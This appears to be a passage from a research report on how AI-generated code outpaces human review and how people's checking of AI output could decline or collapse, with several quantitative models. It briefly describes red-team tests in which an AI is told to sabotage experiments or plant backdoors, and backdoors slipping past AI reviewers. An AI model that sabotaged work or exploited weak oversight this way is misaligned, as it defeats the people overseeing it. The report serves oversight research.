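The most detailed figures come from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

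The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first use and kept rising as developers used the tools more. The cautious estimate for April 2026 is 1.46 times the earlier level. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

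Review did not keep pace.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

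A substantive review here means one with a comment written by a person. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests, so nearly all of the decline in review coverage was a decline in substantive reviews.

For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, about 39 had a substantive review and 11 had no human review. It later handled 310 for every 100 it had handled then, and of those 310, about 65 had a substantive review and 99 had no human review. People were doing more careful reviewing, but nine times as many changes were merged without human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. We would expect this if each person can do only a limited amount of careful reading, though reviewers may also have preferred to spend the time on their own code.

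If each reviewer had as much time as before and each change needed the same effort, the review ratio fell by half. If the effort instead grew in proportion to the median number of lines, the ratio fell by nearly three quarters. We can't tell from either figure whether the ratio began above 1.

The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on output, because the comparison between developers supports a causal claim about output, while the review figures track a single company over time. That company adopted AI unusually eagerly and set no limits on its AI spending, so other companies may see smaller changes.

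### What flat reverts can and can't show

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. They should have become more common if thinner review had let through many more defects. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging an AI-authored change, authors were more likely to open a bug fix, but also more likely to open a new feature. The two increases differed by an insignificant 0.3 percentage points, so authors were busier in general and not especially busy with repairs.

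A flat revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because when a change takes the product down, customers complain and people quickly revert it, whether or not anyone has read the code. It is much weaker evidence about defects that people can find only by reading the code. Suppose 10 per cent of changes are defective and people notice and revert half of those, or 5 per cent of all changes. If the defect rate then doubles but people notice only a quarter of the defects, they still revert 5 per cent of changes, while the share with unnoticed defects triples from 5 to 15 per cent.

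Counting the problems people noticed therefore can't rule out that they have lost the ability to notice problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes some better measures. It defines an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and keeps this separate from oversight capacity because an organisation may have reviewers and not use them. One of its 14 metrics is the defect rate of AI-generated work, broken down by how much review the work received. If barely reviewed changes proved no worse than carefully reviewed ones, a decline in review would matter less. But companies probably send their riskiest changes to their most careful reviewers, so a fair comparison would require extra review for some changes chosen at random.

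Another metric avoids this problem. Testers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors in a sealed-off copy of the company's workflow, then count how many attempts the company's oversight catches. Unlike with real defects, the testers know how many there were to find. Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as low to moderate because the copy has to resemble the real workflow closely.

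### Where coverage held up

Review coverage has not fallen everywhere. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code by the end, but someone other than the author still reviewed close to 80 per cent of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use, about the same share as in 2024.

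The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use than for other pull requests. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few very busy repositories seem to account for it. The detection method also misses a lot of AI use, so some of the changes classed as human will have been AI-written.

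Human review coverage did fall for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, from about half of their changes in early 2024 to 20 per cent in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the June figure was 44 per cent. Much of the fall therefore reflects a change in which repositories were active. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. The accounts are still the closest thing in the data to automated production, and their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent.

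The evidence on depth of review is less reassuring. Reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the figure was 1.82 for changes without detectable AI use and 1.44 for changes with it. Much of this drop comes from longer changes. The monthly totals imply about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not AI use was detected. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, while the average change without detectable AI use grew by about 65 per cent. Attention fell by more than half if longer changes need proportionally more of it, and by about a quarter if they need no more than shorter ones. The true decline is probably somewhere in between, because AI-written code is often wordy and the line counts include automatically generated files.

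*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of pull requests written by AI agents in public projects became more common. More than half of those merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share was about 14 per cent, the same as for human-written pull requests. People seem to have trusted agents too readily at first and then gone back to their usual habits.

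For 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5 per cent for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

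### Does anyone understand it?

Good coverage and depth would matter less if the people responsible no longer understood what they were approving. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Forty-nine per cent said that since AI-assisted coding arrived, authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said this was less common. Forty-seven per cent said their own reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19 per cent said less often. These are impressions, not measurements, but an author who can't explain a change is a fairly direct sign of lost comprehension.

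Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test for it. Independent auditors choose an important piece of AI research, study it without telling the team, and call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible have to explain how the work is designed, how the code behaves, how they made their decisions and what the results mean. They may use AI to navigate the files but not to answer. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody can answer on each important point. They also don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.

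A team that fails the audit must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until it can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The audit would therefore control releases as well as measure understanding. Existing safety frameworks mostly set conditions on what models can do, and Bodkin and colleagues found none that makes further development depend on whether staff understand their own work.

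They give a fictional example to show what an audit could catch. A team has built a tool that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best model to a queue that other teams use. Every change had a reviewer and all the automated tests passed, so ordinary measures of coverage would show nothing wrong. The team leader describes the design well and says the tool excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with typical values. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one has.

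No AI developer has tried these comprehension audits yet, and a pilot of 22 would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. If one piece of work in ten would fail, 22 random audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. That is enough to raise an alarm, but 22 audits are too few to follow a trend. If the failure rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent between two rounds of 22 audits, the standard error of the measured difference would be about 11 percentage points, as large as the change. Early-warning statistics need far more readings than that, so the audits are better suited to checking whether measures that take less time can be trusted.

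### A queue that slows down without tipping

A simple queue shows why review delay is a poor choice for detecting critical slowing down, even though it is the easiest aspect of review to measure.

Suppose that one person reviews changes in the order they arrive. Arrivals are random, and review times vary randomly around an average (in the standard model, both follow exponential distributions). Let ρ be the utilisation, the share of the time the reviewer is busy. It equals one divided by the review ratio, provided that every change goes to review. With the average review time as the unit, the mean time a change spends waiting and under review is

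1/(1 − ρ)

and the queue's recovery time, usually called its relaxation time, is

1/(1 − √ρ)².

| Utilisation | Review ratio | Mean time in the system | Relaxation time | Variance of queue length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 | about 90 | 20 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 10 | about 380 | 90 |
| 98% | 1.02 | 50 | about 9,900 | 2,450 |

If a review takes an hour and the reviewer works forty hours a week, the relaxation time rises from a little over two weeks at 80 per cent utilisation to nearly five years at 98 per cent, because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. A burst of ten extra changes takes about 50 hours to clear at 80 per cent and about 500 hours at 98 per cent, and by then another backlog has usually formed by chance.

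Near full utilisation, the review queue recovers more slowly and its length varies more, as happens near a fold, but the queue has no second stable state. Below full utilisation it has a single typical length, and above it the backlog grows without limit. If arrivals then drop back to 80 per cent of capacity, clearing a backlog of 1,000 changes would take about 5,000 hours, but the queue would return to its old length, so there is no hysteresis. Backlogs that take longer and longer to clear are therefore evidence that a team is short of reviewers, but not that it is near a point of no return.

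### Why delay can improve as review gets worse

Most organisations would not tolerate such a queue for long. They shorten it by reviewing less.

Suppose the reviewer has been working at 80 per cent utilisation with one-hour reviews, and AI then triples the number of changes. The reviewer can keep utilisation at 80 per cent by spending 20 minutes on each change. The mean time in the system is still five review times, but that is now 1 hour 40 minutes instead of five hours, and the relaxation time falls from 90 hours to 30. Someone who tracked only the delay would conclude that the process had become faster and more resilient, even though each change was getting a third of the review time. The average delay across all changes also falls to 1 hour 40 minutes if the reviewer keeps to one-hour reviews and two thirds of the changes skip review.

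At the company that He and colleagues studied, the 90th-percentile time for merged pull requests to get from first draft to merging rose through 2025, peaked near 66 hours, and fell in early 2026. It fell because fewer changes received a substantive human review. For pull requests that did receive one, the 90th percentile peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with roughly 63 before the surge.

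AI developers face the same pressure. In its mid-2026 report on AI building AI, Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that human code review "has become a new bottleneck." The report refers to Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If review takes a fifth of the time spent on a code change and AI makes everything else instant, the work can go at most five times as fast.

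A review bottleneck is in one way a good sign, because it means that code is still waiting for people. But it also makes review the obvious thing to cut. When a change took a week to write, a day of review added little to the total time, but when it takes an hour to write, review takes up nearly all of the total. If a company refuses to merge unreviewed code, the ratio of AI output to review capacity doesn't matter, because output has to slow to the pace of the reviewers. The danger is that competition could make the company drop this rule. Review depth and coverage would then fall, while delay would shorten and so appear to improve.

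### AI reviewers as extra capacity

Many companies hope that AI can do the reviewing too. Growth rates make the case for this stronger than sceptics tend to allow. Naito proves that if the work of review grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the work must eventually exceed the capacity. Hiring only postpones this. At the company He and colleagues studied, volume doubled about every eight months, so doubling the number of reviewers once would delay the problem by about eight months. But Naito also shows that capacity can keep up indefinitely if it grows by at least the same percentage as the work. The number of human reviewers can't grow that fast, but AI review can, because a company that devotes a fixed share of its computing power to review gets more review whenever it gets more output.

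Naito objects that a fallible AI reviewer needs checking itself. It does, but people can check a random sample of its reviews, so the human work doesn't have to grow with the volume. A sample of 500 reviews measures an error rate of 5 per cent to within about one percentage point, whether the AI carried out ten thousand reviews or a million. Sampling fails for rare and serious problems, however. If one change in 100,000 contained a deliberate backdoor that the AI reviewer had missed, a sample of 500 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. An AI reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code.

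Chan and colleagues add that AI systems leave detailed logs, often including their written reasoning, and that companies can monitor the systems continuously in ways people would not accept for themselves. AI may also give researchers more time for oversight by taking over routine coding, although they could just as well use that time to produce more.

There is some direct evidence that AI review helps. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change, and a look back at past incidents on its claude.ai service suggested that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them, which the existing process had missed. But growth in the number of changes could easily cancel this gain. If each change lets through a third fewer bugs, the total returns to its original level once the number of changes has risen by half.

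In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent of the developers who answered said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, most likely because people with too much to review are the ones who turn to AI. The survey can't show how much trouble they would have had without it.

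The effect of AI review on the review ratio depends on how people use it. If the AI explains a change and removes trivial errors so that a person can judge the design in half the time, L falls and the ratio rises. If it approves changes that no person sees, the ratio does not change, even though the AI may catch more defects than a tired human would. This could be sensible for a company that mainly wants fewer bugs, but it does not help people understand the changes, which they need to do if they are going to overrule the AI.

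### How review fares on the five tests

Review coverage can be measured well. The company in He and colleagues' study handled about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, enough to estimate coverage each day to within a few percentage points. Depth of review is harder to measure, and getting harder. Researchers use written comments as a sign that a person has read the code, but many reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey had AI write comments for them, and 23 per cent of those asked had it post some automatically with no further check. A measure based on comments could therefore hold steady even if people stopped reading the code. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be a more reliable measure of depth, if a company planted enough of them.

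As a driver, the review ratio changes quickly by the standards of ecology, but slowly enough for some purposes. On the crude measure of pull requests per reviewer, it halved in about 13 months. For a reviewing habit that settles within two weeks of a shock, the ratio of response time to driver timescale is about 0.04, which is easily low enough for the theory to apply. For a company that needs a year to hire and train reviewers, that ratio is about 0.9, which is too high.

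It is unclear whether coverage or depth of review recovers after a shock, but some data hints that coverage does. In the repositories that Bodkin and colleagues followed throughout, the number of merged AI-written pull requests nearly doubled between January and February 2026, and the share that people reviewed fell from 80 to 71 per cent. In March the share returned to 80 per cent, although the number of merged pull requests had risen again. A state with a balance point should recover like this, but this was only one dip in a noisy monthly series, and the share had also fallen in November, when there was no surge. At the company with the output target, coverage fell and stayed low because management had started to let changes be approved automatically.

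A loss of review capacity could plausibly reinforce itself. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Each review would then take longer, so people would complete fewer reviews and know the code even less well. Incidents can counteract this loop, since an outage tends to make everyone more careful for a while. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether the loop could produce a fold, so the answer has to come from models of how checking might collapse.

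On the last test, a low review ratio does not by itself remove the ability to correct AI. An ordinary software company can stop merging, hire reviewers or return to last month's version. An AI developer faces a greater risk because flaws in its research code can pass into the models it trains, where they may be hard to detect and require a new training run to remove. Its staff could still stop and read the code, but the backlog grows. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 245 of every 310 pull requests went without a substantive review. At the current rate of substantive review, clearing one month's backlog would take nearly four months, even if no new pull requests arrived.

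## How the habit of checking AI could collapse

When AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it, checking can decline without crossing a threshold. Naito's argument about growth rates also appears in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), where the share of work that people can verify falls gradually towards zero.

A tipping point needs a loop in which less checking leads to still less checking. Two models from 2026 include such a loop. In one, people copy colleagues who skip checks, and in the other, overseers who fall behind lose effectiveness faster. Either loop would affect people whose attention is already fading for other reasons.

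### How one person's attention fades

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which treated complacency as reduced attention to whatever the machine is handling. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) draws on research that found people also miss more signals as the signals become rarer and as they spend longer watching. Better AI makes errors rarer, so people are more likely to miss each one that remains.

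Some of the decline in checking is reasonable. Suppose that checking an answer takes 5 minutes and an error that gets through wastes 2 hours. Checking saves time on average as long as more than about 4 per cent of answers are wrong. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the expected saving from a check falls from 12 minutes to 6, or from 7 minutes to 1 after subtracting the time spent checking. A moderate improvement in AI can therefore remove most of a person's reason to check, even when errors also hurt other people who aren't counted in the calculation.

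Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of AI agents weakens attention further. Users have to supervise a plan with many steps while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces records faster than they can read them. It also asks for permission so often that users approve without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The paper connects this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

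Accounts from users are consistent with this. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. But incident reports can't show how often automatic approval causes no problems.

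*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier part of their records to 36.8 per cent in the later part, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code could produce the same pattern, since reviewers only have to explain themselves when they request a change. Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code improved.

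Fading attention can become part of a feedback loop if developers train models on users' approvals. A tired user approves a confident summary without reading the details, training rewards the model for writing such summaries, and the next version is easier to approve without reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility. The loop would run only as fast as developers retrain their models, but each new version would reach all of a model's users at once.

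They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that search engines return documents for a person to judge, whereas agents take actions that a person has to authorise. Checking may also depend less on trust than this account assumes. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check chatbots out of habit, however much they trust them. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, although some of those who trusted the chatbot most accepted its answers unchecked. Such a habit could survive improvements in AI that would otherwise remove the reason to check, at least until colleagues visibly stopped checking.

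### A model in which people copy each other

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates a group of people who repeatedly face a task. Each person can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the AI's answer. People adjust their trust in the AI based on results, but they find out whether an answer was right only if they verify it. Otherwise, they get a vaguer and more favorable impression. Seeing others accept answers unchecked makes doing the same more attractive, an influence Biswas calls social proof.

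To analyse the loop, she reduces the choice to two options, unverified use and care. The balance points then satisfy

u = σ(θ(su − c))

- u is the share of people who use AI unchecked.
- s is the strength of social proof, the extra appeal that unverified use would have if everyone did it.
- c is the advantage of being careful when nobody else skips checks.
- θ is how decisively people choose the option that looks better.
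- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

When su equals c, the two options look equally good and half the people choose each. When c is larger, most people are careful.

The loop can create two stable states only if it is strong enough. Suppose an extra 1 per cent of people start skipping checks. If this leads less than another 1 per cent to do the same, the effect dies out. The ratio of the second increase to the first is θs·u(1 − u), which peaks at θs/4 when half the people skip checks. Two stable states therefore require θs to be greater than 4, and c must also lie in the right range.

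With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6 and there are two stable states when c is between 0.2585 and 0.3415. At c = 0.30, one state has about 7 per cent unverified use and the other about 93 per cent. The dividing line between them is at 50 per cent.

Biswas's equation gives balance points but no speed of return. The simplest way to add one is to assume that each person reconsiders the habit once per unit of time on average:

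du/dt = σ(θ(su − c)) − u

This step is an illustration based on her equation and is not part of her analysis. A small deviation from the careful state then shrinks at the rate 1 − θs·u(1 − u).

| c | Unverified use in the careful state | Dividing line | Recovery rate | Recovery time | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | none | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 7% | 50% | 0.61 | 1.7 | 0.54 |
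| 0.26 | 18% | 25% | 0.13 | 7.6 | 0.88 |

This is critical slowing down, and most of the slowing again comes late. Chance events also become more dangerous as c falls. In a team of twenty at c = 0.30, one or two people would normally skip checks, and more than ten would have to skip them to tip the team. At c = 0.26, three or four would normally skip them, and six would be enough to tip it.

If c falls below 0.2585, unverified use jumps from 21 per cent to about 96 per cent. To restore the careful state, c has to rise above 0.3415, about a third higher than where checking collapsed. A manager who can discipline people for skipping checks may be able to raise c that far within a week. The public has no such manager, so a collapse that a company could quickly reverse could be lasting in a society.

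### Why the simulations showed no jump

Biswas then ran the full model with 400 simulated people who differed in ability and in skill at verifying. As she raised s from 0 to 0.6, the share who verified fell from 29 per cent to 0.2 per cent. She counts anything below 1 per cent as a collapse of verification. But the fall was smooth, and groups that began with low trust in AI reached the same state as those that began with high trust, so there was no hysteresis, even with θ = 30.

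She attributes this to chance events in a finite group, differences between people, and changes in c as trust and task difficulty vary. These factors keep the group away from the range where the fold exists and smooth the transition. In the simple equation, everyone has the same c, so they all reach the point of giving up at the same time. If c varies from person to person, some give up early and others keep checking for longer, so fewer people are close to switching at any one time.

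A rough calculation shows that if c follows a bell curve across the population and s is 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.24 is enough to remove the fold, however decisive people are. The average c in the worked example was about 0.30, so people would have to differ a great deal, but that is plausible for a group that includes both new staff and experts with professional reputations to protect. A team of similar people with similar tasks would be more likely to tip.

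Without hysteresis, weakening social proof should bring checking back along the same path by which it declined. Biswas tested three remedies in a group where people did hard tasks with unreliable AI and could see one another use it without checking (s = 0.3). Regret here means the value people lost by not making the best available choice.

| | Share who verify | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
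| Make verification visible | 100% | 0.07 |
| Reduce the influence of unverified use by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cut the cost of verifying by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

She concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. But the ranking partly reflects the strengths she chose. Visible verification had a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the bad example it had to overcome, and weaker versions achieved only a partial recovery. The regret figures also understate the value of easier checks, because easier checks improve the best available choice too. The regret of people who still don't verify therefore rises, even if they are no worse off than before.

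No one has measured s for checking. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked participants to imagine being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. Participants who imagined having used AI reported more regret than those who imagined having asked a senior analyst, and the difference was smaller when using AI was normal in the office. This supports the idea that other people's behaviour affects how people feel about using AI. But the experiment measured regret about an imagined choice, and the choice was whether to use AI, not whether to check it.

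People's choices can also depend on each other in ways other than copying. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes unchecked delegation as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all were responsible, but each person gains by delegating without checking, no matter what the others do. This game has only one stable outcome, so people would slide towards unchecked delegation without a fold. Hila's second game, about whether members of a small group disclose their use of AI and the origin of their work, has two stable outcomes, because each member does better by matching the others than by differing from them. Whether checking can tip depends on which game it resembles. It resembles the first if people get more done by skipping checks no matter what their colleagues do, and the second if they would be embarrassed to be the only careless member of a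 careful team.

### Oversight that falls behind and wears out

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, put the loop inside the overseeing organisation. They compare the variety of behaviour that overseers can tell apart, V, with the variety that the AI shows, B. Both are in bits, so one more bit means twice as many kinds of behaviour. With their symbols simplified, oversight changes as

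dV/dt = R − (μ + γE)V

R is the oversight that the organisation's investment adds each year. μ is the rate of ordinary decay, as staff leave, standards drift and new models replace the ones people understood. The erosion term, γE, adds to this decay. E is near 0 while V is greater than B and near 1 once V has fallen below B, so the decay rate rises from about μ to about μ + γ. This assumes that overseers who can no longer recognise what the AI is doing also lose their remaining ability to oversee it.

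If the switch is abrupt, V settles at R/μ when oversight is ahead and at R/(μ + γ) when it is behind. With invented values of 10 bits for B, 0.2 a year for μ and 0.3 a year for γ, there are three regimes.

| Oversight added each year (R) | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 5 bits | Oversight always catches up |
| Between 2 and 5 bits | It stays ahead if it starts far enough ahead, and stays behind if it starts far enough behind |
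| Less than 2 bits | It always ends up behind |

At R = 3, for example, oversight can settle at 15 bits or at 6. The middle regime is the hysteresis band, and its width is γB, or 3 bits a year. An organisation that cuts R below 2 for long enough to fall behind has to raise it above 5 to recover, so rebuilding oversight takes two and a half times the R needed to maintain it.

Li and Lu conclude that a single crossing is enough to lose control, even if the investment would have been sufficient in the long run. That is true when R is inside the band, but their three regimes imply that the loss is permanent only for organisations that can't raise R above it.

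This kind of collapse could also arrive without warning. If the switch is abrupt, small deviations in V shrink at the rate μ until oversight falls behind, so there is no critical slowing down. If erosion sets in gradually, recovery does slow, but only when V is close to B. A decay rate of 0.2 a year also means a recovery time of five years, and AI would change too much in that time for the usual statistics to work.

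One surprising claim is that the upper bound on the cost of oversight grows with the AI's scope and not with its capability. The cost, B, is defined as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the scope, or the size of the space of tasks, and S is the capability, or the share of that space the AI covers. With M = 1,023, B is about 9 bits when S is a half and 10 bits when S is 1. Since S can't exceed 1, B can't exceed log₂(1 + M).

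The claim follows from the definition, but cost still rises with capability until it reaches the bound. People also tend to give more capable systems more kinds of work, which raises M and therefore the bound. The logarithm is doubtful too. Li and Lu acknowledge that audit costs in published data rise as a power of scope, so their formula will underestimate the cost of overseeing AI with a very wide scope. Doubling M from 1,023 adds 10 per cent to the cost under their formula, but would add 41 per cent if cost were proportional to the square root of scope.

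The evidence for erosion is thin. Li and Lu cite experiments in which training a model on a narrow task made it misbehave more widely, but those concern the AI, not the people overseeing it. They have not calibrated the rates on any real organisation, and they state that none of their claims has yet been verified on a real system. They also assume that a given investment always produces the same amount of oversight. They concede that oversight might keep up indefinitely if AI auditing made overseers more productive as models improved.

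Li and Lu's closest thing to a field test may count against their theory. In two trials at medical journals, reviewers caught between 21 and 30 per cent of errors. At those rates, it would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers to catch at least 95 per cent. Li and Lu found an average of about 1.3 reviewers per change in four large open-source software projects, and infer that the demands on oversight there are 4.5 to 9.8 times what it can sustain. In their theory, oversight that far below the requirement must collapse, yet these projects have kept working for years. Either their review has collapsed without anyone noticing, or detection rates at medical journals are a poor guide to detection rates in code review, or the theory is wrong. Under one of the tests Li and Lu set for their own theory, the three regimes fail if oversight stays stable in such conditions.

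### When failures bring checking back

Both models leave out a counteracting effect. Skipped checks eventually cause harm, and the people harmed become more careful. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this with a population of users who decide how often to check and a population of developers who decide whether to pay for safety. Users and developers both copy whatever strategy has worked well.

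The outcome depends on the cost of a check. When the cost is low, enough users keep checking that developers keep their systems safe. When it is an eighth of the benefit of safe AI, the model cycles: users check less, developers cut corners on safety, users start checking again, and developers make their systems safe again. When it is a quarter of the benefit, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and users then abandon AI altogether. In Biswas's collapse, by contrast, everyone accepts AI unchecked.

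A single fall in checking is weak evidence of a collapse, because it could be part of a cycle in which checking later recovers. But that recovery depends on users suffering from unsafe AI and being able to switch strategies in response. It would be weak where the harm arrives years later, falls on other people, or stays hidden from anyone who hasn't checked. A subtle flaw in the code that trains the next model could cause harm with all three features.

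### Data that would separate a collapse from a decline

The first requirement is a measure of real checking. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that evidence of overreliance on language models is still sparse, partly because of poor measures. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they recommend planting errors, which would also help measure the depth of code review. Mitchell and colleagues would also watch for review time that doesn't rise as the work becomes more complex, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. Staff who expect planted errors may also check more than usual.

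The data then have to follow individuals or teams. In Yu and colleagues' study, approval climbed fairly steadily from 27.9 per cent in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest tenth. This could mean that each person's checking declined gradually, but the average over 400 people would also climb gradually if each of them switched abruptly at a different time. A fold would show up as two clusters, with some teams checking nearly everything and similar teams checking almost nothing. Clusters alone wouldn't prove a fold, since the teams might differ in some unrecorded way.

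A company could run a more convincing test by showing randomly chosen teams how often their colleagues accept AI output unchecked, which would give an estimate of s. It could raise that visibility in steps and then lower it again. If checking recovered at the same levels of visibility where it had fallen, that would suggest a gradual decline. Hysteresis, where checking recovers only at lower levels of visibility, would suggest a collapse. An equivalent test of Li and Lu's model would reduce investment in oversight and then restore it, while recording how much the AI produces, how much people inspect and how much effort they put in. Li and Lu note that testing their account of erosion requires all three measurements from the same setting.

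Passive monitoring would take longer. If people reconsider their habit about once a week, the autocorrelations in the table describe weekly readings. With fifty readings at each value of c, the rise from 0.41 to 0.54 is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference, about 0.18. The rise from 0.54 to 0.88 is about two and a half times its own standard error and would probably stand out. But by then c would be within 0.002 of the fold, and it would have had to stay there for most of a year while the observer collected the readings.

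## Measuring how much society depends on AI

When an organisation finds that its staff have stopped checking AI output, it can bring the checks back, or switch the AI off until the checks are working again. It can switch the AI off only if it can manage without it for a while, and the same is true of a government that wants to withdraw a dangerous system. Dependence therefore limits how people can correct problems, and it is central to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

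Society's dependence on AI involves three quantities, which people often mix up when they judge dependence by counting users. Adoption is how many people or organisations use AI. Integration is how far they have built their work around it. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply they could replace it with another AI system, older software or people.

An organisation where few staff use AI can depend on it far more than one where most do. Suppose 90 per cent of a consultancy's staff use a chatbot every day to draft and tidy documents. If the chatbot vanished overnight, they would write a little more slowly until they signed up with another provider. Suppose also that only 5 per cent of staff at a public benefits agency use AI, but they run a system that reads every new claim and works out what the claimant is owed. The agency has closed the department that used to do this by hand, so losing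 the system would delay most new payments for months.

### A quarter of businesses, half of employees

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that, in the latest figures, 25.0 per cent of businesses use AI and 28.2 per cent expect to use it within six months. The share using AI was 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

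A business counts as a user if it has used AI in any function in the past two weeks. A shop that drafted one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that approves loans with AI. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so earlier readings form a separate series.

The figure also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, but that those firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Only about a tenth of the sampled businesses responded. With some 117,000 responses, sampling error is tiny, but the result could be far from the true figure if businesses that use AI are more likely to respond.

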